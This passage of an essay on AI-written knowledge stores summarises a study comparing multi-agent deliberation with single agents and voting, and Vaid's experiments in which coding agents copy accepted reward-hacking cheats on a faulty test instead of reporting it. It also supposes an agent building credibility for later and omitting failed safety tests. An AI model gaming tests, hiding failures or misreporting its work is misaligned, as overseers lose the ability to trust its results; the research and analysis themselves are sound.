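The English Wikipedia has banned text from language models in its articles, but other projects want AI agents to write entries and argue about them. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) tested whether such arguments go better with a fixed structure. Four copies of one model had different jobs: defining the problem, suggesting ideas, challenging them and combining them. They had to label each contribution as one of 14 types, such as "propose", "challenge" or "bridge", and record their open disagreements in a shared workspace. The result resembles an argument map.

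Another model scored the final answers from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them. Five of the 45 tasks were routine, and Prakash expected deliberation to be wasted on them. The averages below for the other 40 are calculated from the scores for each type of task.

| Method | All 45 tasks | 40 non-routine tasks | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 8.84 | 8.96 | 3,809 |
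| Simple voting | 8.78 | 8.77 | 31,987 |
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 8.60 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 7.65 | 9,458 |

Structured deliberation scored 0.49 points higher than free debate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the non-routine tasks it scored 0.95 points higher, a significant difference. About 60% of that difference came from ten software design tasks on which free debate did unusually badly.

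Free debate was also the weakest alternative to deliberation. "Simple voting", in which four copies of the model answered separately and a judge model picked the best answer, scored slightly higher than deliberation even on non-routine tasks and used less than a seventh of the tokens. A single agent scored higher still. The experiment is therefore evidence that debate between agents should have some structure, and that it is often better not to use debate at all.

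Deliberation did best on five tasks where each perspective held only part of the necessary information. It scored 9.56 on these, compared with 9.25 for one agent and 9.30 for voting. This result deserves a larger test because people often turn to a crowd when each person knows only part of what is needed. The deliberating agents also produced a minority report on 98% of the tasks, and no other method produced any. Such reports would be valuable in a shared store, but the agents had instructions to write them, and a single agent could be given the same instructions.

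The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models, with its extended reasoning switched off. The scores measured qualities such as completeness and attention to risk, not whether a decision turned out to be right. Prakash also tried removing parts of the method on a subset of 25 tasks. None of the removals lowered the average score below the full version's, so the data don't show which part of the structure matters.

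### What one bad entry can teach

Agents that copy one another's good methods, as the LessWrong series proposed, may also copy bad ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that cheating can spread this way. In its 17 experiments, agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

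Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. The figures for agents who could see a teammate's work come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
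| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |

Agents treated the label partly as permission and often cited it in their written reasoning. But the record also showed them a method that worked, which would explain why many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. This is a problem for a store that keeps its mistakes visible. Harry's withdrawn entry about the notebook's screen, for instance, would still be readable. People benefit from that history, but an agent might treat the entry as an example to follow. A store could hide rejected entries from agents and still show them to people, although Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it.

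Warning the system before it accepted the cheat also worked far better than warning it afterwards. This is a reason to check an agent's contribution before giving it any credibility, rather than starting it with a high score and lowering the score as objections arrive.

The experiments exaggerate the danger to an ordinary knowledge base in one respect. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so cheating was the only way to be accepted, whereas a contributor with a true fact can usually find a source for it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

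Cheating did not carry over much to new agents or, in networks, to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but no agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

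### What readable entries reveal

The cheats in these experiments were visible in the code, so the AI reviewer could detect them by reading it, and it approved only one of 172. To that extent, the LessWrong argument is right that a person or a program can catch a fault in a readable contribution without knowing anything about the agent that wrote it.

But people can read an agent's entries without learning its motive. An agent that adds accurate facts because it is reliable would leave the same entries as one that does so to build credibility for later. To tell them apart, people would need to monitor the agent's other actions and its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

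A defender of the shared store can reply that a contributor's motive doesn't matter if the entry's provenance is sound. If an entry cites Istat for Rome's population of 2,777,979, anyone can check the figure on the Istat page, whether a volunteer, a propagandist or a machine added it. The argument is strongest for proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a valid proof from anyone.

Checking against sources works well for single claims, and a machine can do it nearly as consistently as a second person. Two postgraduates working with Fan and colleagues took about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten AI answers about research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and an automated checker agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. The automated checks cost well under a dollar per answer, which is cheap enough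 to check every entry in a large store.

It works less well for a collection of claims, since an agent could add fifty accurate statements about safety tests that a company's model passed and none about the tests it failed. Someone has to look for what is missing to catch this. Motive matters again here because it determines whose omissions are worth looking for.
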